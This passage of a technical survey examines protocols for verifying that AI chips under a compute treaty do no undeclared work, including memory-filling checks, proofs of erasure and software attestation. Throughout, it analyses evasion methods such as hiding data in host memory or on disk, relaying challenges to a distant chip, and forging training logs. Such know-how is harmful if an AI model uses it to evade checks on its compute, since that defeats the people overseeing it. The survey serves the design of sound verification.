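The definition doesn't catch work whose results the owner has completely discarded, since the final record would contain no sign of it. This is probably acceptable, because the owner gains nothing from such work, but it means the definition limits what the owner gains and not what the chips did. Covering everything the chips did would require a record of every moment in the period, and S would have to imitate all of it.

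The budget r has to account for repeated runs of the protocol, because an owner who saves partly trained weights every evening can use another r operations on them the next day. If the treaty allows R operations of undeclared work in a year and the protocol runs daily, r can be at most R/365. Full-trace leakage also treats everything in the trace as harmless, including replies that could serve as training data for another model. Whoever writes ℓ has to judge whether the whole trace is harmless, because this can't be settled mathematically.

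A protocol that only exchanges messages cannot meet the definition on a machine with plenty of spare capacity. In the earlier example of two identical clusters, the owner who spent 60 spare hours on secret training sent the same proof as the owner who left those hours idle. An ideal owner with a budget of five hours could not match the record of the owner who trained in secret. The protocol must therefore reduce the spare capacity to r, or the verifier must establish by other means that it is that low.

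### When proofs do not combine

A verifier would want to run such a protocol every day and combine it with other checks. Simulation definitions are popular partly because they often allow this. If a component is indistinguishable from an ideal one, a composition theorem lets a cryptographer prove a system secure with the ideal component and then substitute the real one.

*Careful with Composition* (Ristenpart, Shacham and Shrimpton, 2011) showed that this can fail when an adversary's memory is limited between stages, which is the situation a memory exhaustion protocol tries to create. In the paper's example, a client stores a file M on a server and later checks that the server still has it by sending a random challenge C. The server has to return Hash(M‖C), the hash of the file followed by the challenge.

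The scheme is secure if the hash function is a random oracle, an idealised function whose every output is an independent random string. Suppose that M has p bits and that the server keeps only n bits after seeing it. If challenges have k bits, answers have v bits, and the server makes q calls to the hash function, it succeeds with probability at most

q/2^(p−n) + 1/2^v + q/2^k

If the file is only 200 bits longer than what the server keeps, and challenges and answers are 256 bits each, even 2⁸⁰ calls give a chance of about 2⁻¹²⁰.

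Real hash functions usually process their input block by block and carry forward only a short internal state. So the server can process M once, save the internal state and delete the file. When a challenge arrives, it continues from the saved state and gets the right answer every time. If the state has 256 bits, the server needs to store only 32 bytes, however large the file was.

Cryptographers had proved that hash functions of this type were "indifferentiable" from a random oracle, and widely believed that the functions could therefore safely replace one in any system. The proofs were correct, but the composition theorem covers only an adversary that keeps all its memory throughout, because the simulator in the proof needs a record of its earlier steps. In the storage audit, the server has the file at one stage and receives the challenge at another, with only a short string carried between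 them, and the simulator's record may not fit in that string. Ristenpart and colleagues report that universal composability, a widely used framework for combining protocols, has related limitations.

Putting the challenge first, as in Hash(C‖M), fixes this scheme, but its security needs a direct proof. Ristenpart and colleagues define a stronger property, reset indifferentiability, which requires the simulator to work even if someone can reset it to its initial state at any time. This restores a general composition theorem, but they prove that a wide class of efficient single-pass hash constructions cannot satisfy it.

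The example is a reason not to assume that a compute verification protocol that is safe for one day, or with an idealised hash function, stays safe when combined with others. Even where the original theorem applies, the adversary in its proof has to run the simulator once for every query, so a million queries require a million runs. Cryptographers can usually ignore this extra computation as long as it stays feasible, but here it could use up the whole of the fixed budget r.

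### What final weights cannot show

Researchers who study machine unlearning have faced a practical version of the same question. Unlearning means removing the influence of certain training examples from a model, for instance when someone withdraws permission to use their data. The model's owner then has to convince someone that the current model does not depend on those examples.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights cannot show whether it has unlearned an example, because training on different data can lead to the same weights. The same model could then count both as having unlearned the example and as not having unlearned it, and its owner could satisfy a definition based on the weights by doing nothing.

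A verifier seems able to learn more from a log of the training run, which records the weights after each step and the small batch of examples used for the next update. The verifier repeats each step and accepts if the result is within some distance ε of the recorded weights. The tolerance is necessary because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result slightly through rounding.

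Thudi and colleagues showed how to exploit it. An update depends only on the average effect of a batch, so a different batch can produce nearly the same update. For each step that used the unwanted example, the owner tries many random batches without it and records the one whose update is closest to the original. The owner leaves the weights in the log alone and changes only the record of which batches produced them. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they proved that for data drawn from the same distribution, the probability that a suitable forgery exists approaches 1 as the batches grow.

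Later work disputes how well forgery works in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the normal differences between repeated runs for several types of network, including transformers, the type behind language models. Existing forgeries left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets ε at the level of these normal differences would catch them. For simple networks, forging with no error at all means solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but the owner needs one that is a valid example, such as an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. The researchers conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

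*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the view that accidental forgeries are rare. It bounds the share of possible data that could serve as a forgery by ε^(m/2), where m is roughly the number of directions in which changing an example noticeably changes the update. With ε = 0.01 and m = 20, the bound is 10⁻²⁰. But the result on random sampling excludes data engineered for the purpose, which a dishonest owner would try to produce. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning with defences against two published forging methods. These defences are useful but don't rule out unpublished methods.

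So the original attack looks weaker than it did in 2021, at least against a careful verifier. The argument about final weights still holds, because a verifier who has only the weights has no log to check.

The best current definition of unlearning resembles the simulation definition above. It compares the model after unlearning with one produced by a reference procedure that never had the deleted data. For every set of possible models, the probability that the resulting model is in that set may differ between the two procedures by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means that less of the deleted data's influence remains.

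*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a test for such claims. The auditor takes a pool of data batches, trains a model on a random half, and applies the unlearning algorithm to that half. It then guesses from the resulting model which batches were in the training data. If unlearning works perfectly, the guesses should be right about half the time. Better results over repeated runs give a lower bound on ε. For algorithms without a mathematical guarantee, the bound frequently exceeded 50 to 60, and e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, so those algorithms offered practically no assurance. For algorithms with a guarantee, the bounds were very small. A high bound refutes a claim, but a low one only means that this auditor failed to refute it. The auditor must also run the algorithm repeatedly on data of its own choosing, so the audit tests the algorithm rather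 than what a particular owner did.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that an owner can make an auditable claim only about the procedure, namely that they used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. They suggested supporting this claim with verifiable computation. The resulting proof could show that the owner correctly retrained a model without the deleted data, but not that they deleted the old model, which might still be on a disk with everything it learned.

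## Can a machine be shown to have had no room for other work?

An owner who secretly trains a model has to store it during training, so a verifier can try to prevent this by filling the available storage space. The simplest case is an owner who has promised to compute nothing. Inspectors could check that promise without cryptography, but the December 2025 note analyzes this case because the methods might also work on machines running an allowed task.

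### Filling the memory

The note's simplest protocol assumes that the prover has a computer with S bits of memory and no disk, helper or second machine. At the start of the period, the verifier sends 0.99S random bits. At the end, it asks for them back and reports the prover if any bit has changed.

A counting argument shows why the prover can't make room by storing the bits more compactly. Let R be the random string and n its length. Suppose that at some moment the prover keeps only n − k bits that depend on R. Those bits have at most 2^(n−k) possible settings, and each setting leads to one final answer. The prover can therefore return at most 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings that the verifier might have sent, so

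Pr[the prover returns R] ≤ 2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k)

If the prover makes random choices, the same bound holds for every outcome of those choices. On an H100 with 100 GB of memory, n is about 7.9 × 10¹¹. A prover trying to free 100 bits, enough for a dozen letters, would succeed at most once in 10³⁰ attempts. Compression software does not help, because it relies on patterns that hardly any random strings have.

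The bound holds regardless of the prover's computing power, which is rare in this field. It also holds throughout the period, because a prover who loses part of R cannot recover it later.

### Borrowing a full memory

The memory must always contain enough information to rebuild R, but the prover may change the bits in any way it can undo. If a register, a small piece of memory holding one number, contains r, the prover can add v to it and later subtract v to restore r. To subtract v, the prover must either have kept a copy or be able to recompute it. A copy takes up free memory, so borrowing the register would gain nothing. The filled 99% can therefore help only with values that the machine can recompute.

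Even so, it can do useful work. For example, suppose the prover wants to count the routes from s to t in a network of four junctions joined by one-way streets, where s leads to a and b, and both lead to t. The prover has four registers, all full of the verifier's numbers.

| Step | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's numbers | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Add s to a and to b | 5 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
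| Add a and b to t | 5 | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| Subtract everything in reverse order | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The prover records the 23 in its free memory and then undoes the additions. It raises s from 5 to 6 and repeats the procedure, and this time t reaches 25. The prover undoes the additions again and lowers s back to 5, which restores all the verifier's numbers. The number of routes is 25 minus 23, or 2. The starting numbers don't affect this result because they contribute equally to both totals.

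This is a small version of an algorithm by James Cook and Edward Pyne, which *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (Chmel, Dudeja and colleagues, 2026) describes and improves. The real algorithm keeps only remainders after division by a prime, so the registers never overflow. It chooses the prime at random because the number of routes could be a multiple of any fixed prime, and the difference would then come out as zero. According to Chmel and colleagues, the algorithm is simple enough to use in practice and only slightly slower than an ordinary search with empty memory.

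This is called catalytic computation because the borrowed memory, like a chemical catalyst, makes the process possible and comes out unchanged. The standard definition appears in *The Structure of In-Place Space-Bounded Computation* (2025), co-written by Nathan Sheffield, who advised the note on this subject. A problem with an n-bit input belongs to catalytic logspace if a program can solve it with read-only access to the input, free memory proportional to log n, and borrowed memory of up to some fixed power of n. The note's class Y_ε uses the same rules, but with 1% of the memory free and 99% borrowed. A prover who has to return R can still compute anything in Y_ε, so the protocol can at best guarantee that the prover computed nothing outside that class.

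Y_ε is also somewhat generous to the prover, because it includes a read-only input as large as the whole memory. A machine with no disk would have nowhere to store that input.

### Is borrowed memory useful?

The note suggests thinking of Y_ε as whatever fits in the free 1%, since the borrowed part is "probably not particularly useful". Experts once held the same view. Quanta Magazine's *Catalytic Computing Taps the Full Power of a Full Hard Drive* recounts how Michal Koucký asked colleagues in Amsterdam what one could do with memory that was already full. Harry Buhrman, who led the group, expected to prove that such memory was useless, but could not.

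Buhrman, Koucký and three others published the opposite result in 2014. According to *Fully Characterizing Lossy Catalytic Computation* (2024), they showed that borrowed memory helps a program with very little free memory at least as much as random choices would, or even the ability to guess correctly at every step. Borrowed memory also lets such a program evaluate any circuit in a class called TC¹. These circuits have few layers, and each gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, so they are similar to simple neural networks.

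They also showed that fast randomised programs that never give a wrong answer can solve every problem in catalytic logspace, which limits how much full memory can help. Most theorists believe that such programs can do far less than the same amount of empty memory would allow. Full memory is therefore useful, but probably much less useful than empty memory.

The best-known application is tree evaluation, a problem laid out like a knockout tournament. Each match combines two numbers into one, which goes into the next round, and the task is to find the number the final produces. A program seems to need memory to hold results until it uses them. Stephen Cook and Pierre McKenzie, who devised the problem, offered $100 to anyone who could prove them wrong about how much memory it needs. In 2020 James Cook, Stephen's son, and Ian Mertz won the money with an algorithm that calculates in the same memory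 it uses for storage. Quanta Magazine reports that their improved 2023 version needs barely more memory than the smallest standard class allows. *Streaming with Catalytic Memory* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) reports a solution that uses a logarithmic amount of free memory and far less borrowed memory than earlier catalytic methods needed.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 cover more practical problems. *An Operator Approach to Register Programs for Catalytic Computing* (2026) lists several that theorists have placed in catalytic logspace, including matching (pairing up as many members of a network as possible). Chmel and colleagues added edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another.

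The note's view is therefore wrong as a general statement. But these theorems concern programs with almost no free memory, and a prover with 1 GB free is much less constrained. For the route-finding problem, an ordinary search needs about two bits per junction, so 1 GB is enough for 4 billion junctions. The catalytic method needs a whole register per junction. At 64 bits per register, 99 GB of borrowed memory is enough for about 12 billion junctions, about three times as many as the ordinary search can handle with 1 GB.

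Some of the theorems don't apply to such a machine. Pyne showed how to remove the randomness from any program by giving it borrowed memory equal to the square of its free memory. With 8 billion free bits, that would take 8 billion gigabytes of borrowed memory.

Training looks harder still. Route-finding works because it uses only addition, so the unknown contents cancel in a single subtraction. Suppose instead that the prover wants the product xy, but can hold x and y only on top of unknown contents r and q. It has to combine four products:

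(r + x)(q + y) − r(q + y) − (r + x)q + rq = xy

To form all four, the prover must add x and y to the registers and then subtract them again, so it must run the programs for x and y twice each. If x and y are themselves products of the same kind, each of those runs requires four more, so a calculation with d levels of multiplication takes about 4^d runs. Twenty levels would take about 10¹² runs. Training passes data through dozens of layers and repeats this for thousands of updates, each depending on the one before.

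Theorists know better methods for particular problems, and nobody has proved that training lies outside Y_ε. Since Y_ε has no time limit, such a proof may be impossible. No known method makes borrowed memory useful for training in a reasonable time. This is good evidence for the note's view, but it would not satisfy the definition of L-security.

### From arbitrary contents to random ones

A catalytic program must restore its borrowed memory whatever that memory contained. A cheating prover has an easier job because the verifier's bits are random. It can use a method that works on typical strings and fails on a few rare ones, so it might be able to compute things outside Y_ε. The note covers this in one sentence, citing Sheffield's view that the two cases are equivalent under some reasonable assumptions about circuits.

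Koucký, Mertz and Sami (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing*. They assume that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory require enormous circuits. They use such a problem to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that small circuits cannot distinguish from a random one. Suppose a method works for most memory contents but not for the actual contents, τ. The program picks a seed and flips the bits of τ wherever the generator's output has a 1. The result looks random, so the method will probably work on it. The program then flips the same bits back to restore τ. If it tries every seed, it is certain to find one that works. The proof first converts the method into one that never damages its borrowed memory, so a failed attempt does no harm.

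This supports the note, with two reservations. The theorem preserves the amount of free memory only up to a constant factor. Theorists usually ignore such factors, but a factor of 100 would turn a 1% allowance into the whole machine. The number of seeds also grows exponentially with the free memory. Trying them all is manageable for a program with 40 free bits, but no computer could ever do it for one with 8 billion. That is acceptable only because Y_ε has no time limit. If the class took time into account, as the note's author thinks it probably should, this proof would no longer work.

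In a September 2026 preprint, OpenAI gave a proof that randomness adds nothing to ordinary computation with very little memory. Koucký and colleagues do not know whether this result could replace their assumption in a closely related theorem.

According to the same research, a verifier that accepts e wrong bits out of c gives the prover roughly e log c bits of extra free memory. On an H100, accepting 1,000 wrong bits would give the prover about 5 kilobytes, so the verifier can safely tolerate a few memory faults.

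A prover that gambles raises a different problem. For any yes-or-no question, however much memory it needs, the prover can wipe the verifier's data with a probability of 2% and use the whole memory to compute the answer. Otherwise it guesses at random. Its answers are right 51% of the time, but the verifier reports it only 2% of the time. Koucký and colleagues use this trick to show that a machine allowed to destroy its borrowed memory in this way is as powerful as one with empty memory. If being right slightly more than half the time counted as computing the answer, no protocol of this type could be L-secure. The definition should instead be based on how often the verifier catches a prover in the periods when it did the work, which here is every time.

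### A short seed and a deadline

Sending 99 GB to every chip is slow. The note assumes a connection of 0.1 GB per second between verifier and chip, so the data takes 990 seconds to arrive and another 990 seconds to return. A verifier who ran the protocol every hour would spend more than half of each hour on transfers. While the data is arriving, the memory is on average half empty, and the prover can use the empty part.

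The note's other protocol replaces the long random string with a 100-bit seed x₀. The prover uses the seed to compute a table Hslow(x₀), which is as long as that string and deliberately slow to compute, and keeps it in memory. The verifier then sends one 100-bit challenge after another. The prover stretches each challenge xₜ to the length of the table by using SHA-256 to hash it together with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. It multiplies the stretched challenge and the table bit by bit, adds up the results, and reports whether the total is odd or even. For example, if the table were 1011 and the stretched challenge 0110, only the third position would have a 1 in both, so the total would be 1 and the answer "odd".

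The verifier reports any prover who gives a wrong answer or takes longer than 2 × t_honest, where t_honest is the time an honest prover needs for this. The time needed to rebuild a missing 1% of the table, t_cheat, has to be much longer than 2 × t_honest.

The counting argument no longer applies, because the whole table can be computed from 100 bits. A prover could delete the table and rebuild it later from those bits. The deadline prevents this, so the security now depends on an assumption about how fast anyone can compute Hslow.

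A prover can guess a one-bit answer correctly half the time, but each challenge tests the entire table at once. If the prover is missing k bits and can't predict them, the challenge skips all of them with probability 2^(−k). Otherwise, the prover can only guess the answer. A prover missing even 20 bits therefore does almost no better than guessing, and passes seven challenges in a row less than 1% of the time. If the verifier asked for single bits of the table instead, a prover missing 1% of it would pass seven challenges about 97% of the time, counting lucky guesses.

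The note sets t_cheat to at least ten times the interval between challenges. A prover who deletes part of the table and then rebuilds it therefore has to guess at least ten answers, and goes undetected about once in a thousand attempts.

### The timing on an H100

The note leaves open whether the scheme works on real hardware, but it lists rounded figures for an H100. They include 100 GB of memory, a memory read speed of 10^3.5 (about 3,160) GB per second, and a disk read speed of 10 GB per second.

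Reading the whole memory once takes about 32 milliseconds. If an honest prover had to do nothing else, the deadline would be twice that, 64 milliseconds, and in that time the disk can deliver 0.64 GB. The prover could therefore keep 0.64 GB of the table on disk, fetch it for every challenge, and still meet the deadline. Together with the 1 GB that the verifier never filled, this would leave 1.64 GB for other work, which is still close to the intended 1%. But the margin is small. The disk can deliver a full gigabyte in 100 milliseconds, so to prevent the prover from keeping a full gigabyte there, an honest answer must take less than 50 milliseconds, and reading the memory already takes 32.

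The protocol as written falls far short of this. To stretch one challenge, the prover must compute SHA-256 about 3 billion times, each taking roughly 2,000 simple operations. At the note's figure of about 10¹² operations per second for the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, the hashing takes about six seconds. With a 12-second deadline, the prover could keep the entire table on disk and stream it through the chip for every challenge.

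The note's figure for these units is too low, as NVIDIA lists a peak of 67 trillion operations per second. Even at that speed, the hashing would take about 90 milliseconds and the disk could deliver nearly 2 GB by the deadline, so the verifier needs a much faster way to stretch a challenge. The note suggests a slower one, so that an honest answer takes as long as the gap between challenges, but this would give the disk even more time.

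The assumed timing of the challenges is also far off. At 0.1 GB per second, sending 100 bits takes about an eighth of a microsecond. The note assumes for simplicity that an honest answer takes equally long, though it states that there is no reason why it should. Just reading the memory takes about 250,000 times as long. The note also ties the minimum for t_cheat to the connection speed, which makes it 1.25 microseconds, so a prover could rebuild the missing part of the table many times before the deadline.

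This is easier to fix. The verifier can send a challenge every 64 milliseconds and choose Hslow so that rebuilding 1% of the table takes the whole chip 0.64 seconds, or ten challenge intervals. Computing the full table at the start then takes about a minute, which is acceptable because the definition allows a fixed start-up overhead.

### Storage outside the model

An AI chip sits in a server, known as the host, that has its own processor and memory. The note's model includes a disk and a processor but leaves out the host's memory, which is much faster than the disk. If the chip reads its own memory at speed m and other storage at speed d, and the deadline is twice the time needed to read the chip's memory, the prover can keep a fraction 2d/m of the data in that other storage, regardless of the size of the chip's memory.

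NVIDIA lists the H100's memory speed as 3,350 GB per second and its connection to the host as 128 GB per second, or 64 GB per second in each direction. Newer chips have much faster connections to the host. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, measured 3,963 GB per second from a GB200 chip's own memory and 304 GB per second from the host's.

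| Where the prover keeps the data | Speed into the chip (GB/s) | Speed of the chip's own memory (GB/s) | Share available by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, by the note's figures | 10 | 3,160 | 0.6% |
| Host memory, H100 | 64 | 3,350 | 3.8% |
| Host memory, GB200 | 304 | 3,963 | 15% |

On a GB200, which has almost 200 GB of memory per chip, 15% is about 30 GB. That is far more than the 2 GB that was supposed to be free, and enough for a model with several billion weights.

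Even the tightest deadline an honest owner can meet would only halve these shares, because the prover can fetch data from the host while it reads the chip's own memory. So on either chip, no deadline that an honest owner can meet would enforce a 1% allowance while the host's memory remains available.

The prover can also avoid moving the data. Whether a total is odd or even depends only on whether each of its two parts is odd or even, so the host's processor could store part of the table, work out its part of each answer, and send the chip a single bit. The note acknowledges this problem and calls the defence "fairly dicey". On the note's own figures, the defence fails, because the host has about 3% of the speed of the chip's ordinary arithmetic units and could therefore handle about 6% of the table within a deadline of twice the honest time.

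The author proposes replacing the sum with a matrix multiplication, which AI chips have special circuits for. By the same figures, these circuits are about 3,000 times as fast as the host, which would reduce the host's possible share to about 0.06%. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), an H100 can perform about 214 operations for each byte it reads before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A challenge could therefore include a lot of multiplication without slowing the honest answer.

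This would also help because a simple sum leaves the multiplication circuits idle, and a prover could use them for a small job that fits in the free memory. The processor also has about 125 MB of internal storage, counting its registers and caches, that filling the main memory does not fill. That amount is well within a 1% allowance, but the storage is right next to the idle circuits.

A more distant helper could even take over the whole test. Each challenge is only 100 bits long and each answer is one bit, so almost any connection can carry them. If an honest answer takes 32 milliseconds and the deadline is 64, the spare 32 milliseconds are enough for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a second H100 some 3,000 km away and back. That chip could store the table and give all the answers while the declared chip did other work. Each undeclared chip could free one declared chip completely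 in this way, but using another declared chip would gain the owner nothing because it has its own table to store. The verifier must therefore cut the machine off from outside help or set a much tighter deadline.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a real H100. The researchers stored 60 GB of random challenge data on the chip and requested a hash that depended on it, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart. When all the data was in the host's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, and the two cases were easy to tell apart. Running a language model with 72 billion weights on the same chip pushed part of the challenge data out to the host and visibly delayed the answers. The test used little power and barely slowed the chip's normal work.

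This shows that a verifier can detect a large model that needs most of the chip's memory. It is much weaker evidence that a verifier could enforce a 1% allowance. Filling 60 GB of an 80 GB chip leaves about 20 GB free. If the delay is proportional to the amount of data moved, hiding 1% of the challenge data would add only 3.5 milliseconds, which normal variation in network traffic might conceal. Monfared and colleagues report no error rates and say that their measurements are not cryptographic proof. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats "memory pinging" only as an optional addition to the recording devices on a data centre's cables.

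A verifier could also fill the host's memory and then its disks, leaving the prover nowhere to move data. Filling the disks takes by far the longest. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports experiments for the engineering firm Amodo Design in which a drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 MiB per second when filled completely. The estimate for a single GB200 unit was 43 minutes without the disks and about 24 hours with them.

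## How have proofs of erasure, attestation and storage defined the absence of anything else?

Security researchers have long wanted to show that a cheap device, such as a wireless sensor, contains nothing except its proper software. Cryptocurrency designers have wanted a related assurance that a participant has really set aside disk space. Both groups' protocols are the nearest existing models for a memory-based check on AI chips, but they prove different statements.

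| Kind of protocol | What a successful run proves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | At some moment, the memory held the verifier's data and almost nothing else | Known memory size, little or no outside help |
| Attestation by timed checksum | At some moment, the memory held the expected program | Known hardware, no faster way to compute the checksum |
| Proof of space | The prover kept at least a certain amount of data | Usually an idealised hash function |

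### Wiping a device clean

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik aimed to ensure that no malicious software could remain on a device, instead of trying to detect it. In their simplest protocol, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory, the device returns them, and the verifier sends the new program. The counting argument from the previous section shows that nothing else can survive in that memory. A small read-only memory holds the routines for sending and receiving, because the random bits overwrite everything else.

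The proof of erasure assumes that the verifier knows the memory size, that the attacker cannot change the hardware, and that the device communicates with nobody else during the protocol. These assumptions are reasonable when someone is cleaning their own sensor and the adversary is a program running on it. Under a treaty, the adversary is the owner, who can add memory, alter the firmware or connect the device to another computer. Perito and Tsudik remark that software attestation is impossible against modified hardware, so a treaty verifier would have to inspect the machine before relying on a proof of erasure.

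Returning every bit is slow over a sensor's radio. Returning a hash of the bits would be faster but insecure, because the device could hash them as they arrive and store none of them, like the cheating server in the storage audit. Perito and Tsudik instead use the last 128 or more bits as the key for a keyed hash of all the earlier bits. The device can't start computing the hash until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest keyed hash took 28 seconds.

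They also consider hashing only a random selection of blocks. If malicious code occupies 51 of 5,120 blocks and the device has to hash 512, their formula gives a detection probability of

1 − (1 − 51/5120)^512 ≈ 99.4%

The paper prints 99.94%, which looks like a slip.

These methods establish a device's state at only one moment. A device that passes may have worked on anything beforehand and already sent the results elsewhere, and it can start again afterwards. That is enough for a software update, but a treaty verifier, who cares about months of activity, would have to repeat the wipe. Each wipe then erases anything the owner has trained since the last one, unless it left the machine first. If the verifier also controls what is loaded after each wipe, each interval starts from a known state. With repeated wipes, the machine's history therefore depends largely on its traffic, which is easier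 to record.

### Shorter messages and distant helpers

Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, avoided sending so much data by designing hash functions that a device cannot compute with s bits of storage but can compute with slightly more. The verifier sends a short seed, and a correct answer shows that the device used more than s bits to compute it.

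The construction uses a graph in which each point's label is the hash of the labels of the points that lead to it. In a small pyramid, the bottom row has labels a, b and c, which the device can derive from the seed at any time. The next row has H(a, b) and H(b, c), and the top label is the hash of those two. To compute the top label, the device needs room for three labels, provided it overwrites those it no longer needs. Room for two is not enough, however long the device runs, because while it holds H(a, b) it has only one place left, and computing H(b, c) requires both b and c.

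Computing a pyramid with N labels in the bottom row takes about N²/2 hash computations and enough memory for N labels. Kazana (2012), in *Security against space-restricted physical attacks*, uses such graphs and proves results about them in the random oracle model. Kazana warns that the same model could be used to "prove" that the insecure protocol that hashes all the random bits at once is secure, and therefore applies the hash function only to short inputs.

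The quadratic computation hardly matters on small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers. On the fastest device, the protocol of Dziembowski and colleagues erased 8 KB in 1.9 seconds, while Perito and Tsudik's took 23.2 seconds because of the slow Bluetooth connection. On a slower device with a simpler connection, Dziembowski's protocol took 10 seconds to erase 2 KB and Perito and Tsudik's took 2.9. No protocol was best on every device. Each test erased only a fixed part of the memory, since overwriting more could have damaged the running program.

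The quadratic computation is impractical for an AI chip with 100 GB of memory. The memory could hold about 3 billion 32-byte labels, which would require about 5 × 10¹⁸ hashes. At the 41 million hashes per second that samdorey reports for a fast function on a server processor, this would take about 3,800 years. A later protocol by Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias avoids the quadratic computation, but provably erases only 1/32 of the memory.

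Sending a short seed makes it easier for the device to get outside help, because any computer that learns the seed can work out the answer. Until 2019, every protocol of this type assumed that the device was isolated from other computers. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proposed relying on response times instead, but its symbolic model could not measure how much memory a cheating device kept free. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues point out that a device could cheat by discarding any data that the remaining challenges could no longer reach.

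Their own definition splits the adversary into a device and a distant helper with unlimited memory and computing power. Before each challenge, the helper may fill M bits of the device's memory with any data. The device must then answer the random challenge alone, because the deadline is too short for a message to reach the helper and return.

In one of their protocols, the verifier fills the memory with m random blocks of w bits each, and each challenge asks for one block. If the device uses at most M bits, and M is no more than mw − m − w, its chance of passing r challenges is at most

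(1 − k/m)^r + m(m + 1)/2^w

where k = (mw − m − w − M + 1)/w, rounded up. The first term is the chance that no challenge hits one of at least k blocks that the device can't supply. The second covers unusually lucky random data, and is negligible for blocks of 256 bits.

By this bound, a device that holds back 1% of a large memory will fail on at least 0.6% of these blocks. About 1,130 challenges reduce its chance of passing to below one in a thousand. Gil-Pons and colleagues consider hundreds of challenges inefficient for small devices and use 71, which guarantee the erasure of 90% of the memory. On a data-centre link with a deadline of one millisecond per challenge, 1,130 challenges would take little more than a second, so an AI verifier could use the stricter test.

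Passing shows that the device used more than M bits at some point in the protocol. But a distant helper can keep a copy of whatever the device had to delete and send it back after the last challenge. Over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, 100 GB would return in two seconds. With a relaxed isolation requirement, a wipe under a treaty therefore still shows that the memory was full, but a half-trained model could be back almost immediately unless the verifier limits what enters the machine.

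### Checking the contents instead of replacing them

Software attestation leaves a device's program in place and checks whether it is the right one. SWATT (2004) makes the device compute a checksum of its memory, reading addresses in an unpredictable order that depends on a seed from the verifier. Malware can pass only by keeping the original contents somewhere and redirecting some of the reads, which causes a delay that the verifier looks for. Pioneer (2005) applied software attestation to ordinary computers and tried to guarantee that a chosen program then ran without tampering.

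A statement about the exact contents of memory is closer to the only-allowed guarantee than a statement about erasure. But the method depends on the checksum routine being as fast as the hardware allows, which its designers had no proof of. An attacker with a faster routine can hide the delay that tampering causes. Claude Castelluccia and colleagues published attacks on several schemes in 2009, and Perito and Tsudik summarise these attacks. Some schemes checked only the device's program memory. Some used checksums so simple that an attacker could compute the right result over altered memory. Because ordinary programs compress well, attackers could also compress the legitimate program and hide their own code in the freed space.

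Filling spare memory with random data prevents a device from storing anything else there only if the device can't regenerate the data. Perito and Tsudik make this objection to a scheme in which the device derives the random data from a short seed.

Frederik Armknecht and colleagues formally defined attestation in 2013. In their definition, an adversary with unlimited computing power prepares the device in advance, but the device must then answer the verifier alone, using its own limited computing power. The protocol is secure if the verifier detects a device in the wrong state with high probability. Bursuc and colleagues credit this work with a security proof for a protocol similar to SWATT but raise two problems. An outside computer could still produce the answer, and the checksum takes so long to compute that a cheater has time to compensate for small changes. Armknecht and colleagues had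 suggested splitting the test into many short rounds, the approach that Bursuc and colleagues developed for erasure.

Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo aimed for a stronger result in 2019. After their protocol runs, either the machine holds all and only the content that a nearby verifier chose, and starts running from that state, or the verifier discovers that something else is there. They model the machine as a "concrete word random access machine", an abstract version of a real processor with a fixed word length, limited memory and a realistic instruction set. Because the model specifies the instructions, one can prove how many a task requires.

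The task is to evaluate a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the memory contents and on fresh random numbers from the verifier. For four coefficients, the honest method is

v₃x³ + v₂x² + v₁x + v₀ = ((v₃x + v₂)x + v₁)x + v₀

with all arithmetic modulo a prime. This is Horner's rule, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient after the first. Gligor and Woo prove that on their machine no program can do the job in less time or less memory, except with a small probability. Extra content would need memory or extra instructions, and so would show up as a wrong or late answer.

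The proof does not assume that any problem is hard. Most cryptography relies on problems believed to take an astronomical number of steps on any computer, but nobody has proved that they do. Gligor and Woo need only a lower bound of a few instructions per word of memory on a single, fully specified machine, and bounds this modest can sometimes be proved. However, the verifier needs an exact specification of the real machine, including the controllers of its attached devices, and the theorem applies only to a machine that matches it. For an AI server, the specification would have to cover thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel.

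"All and only" also describes the machine's starting state, but once the chosen program is running, its inputs can bring in new data and work.

### Proving that space is in use

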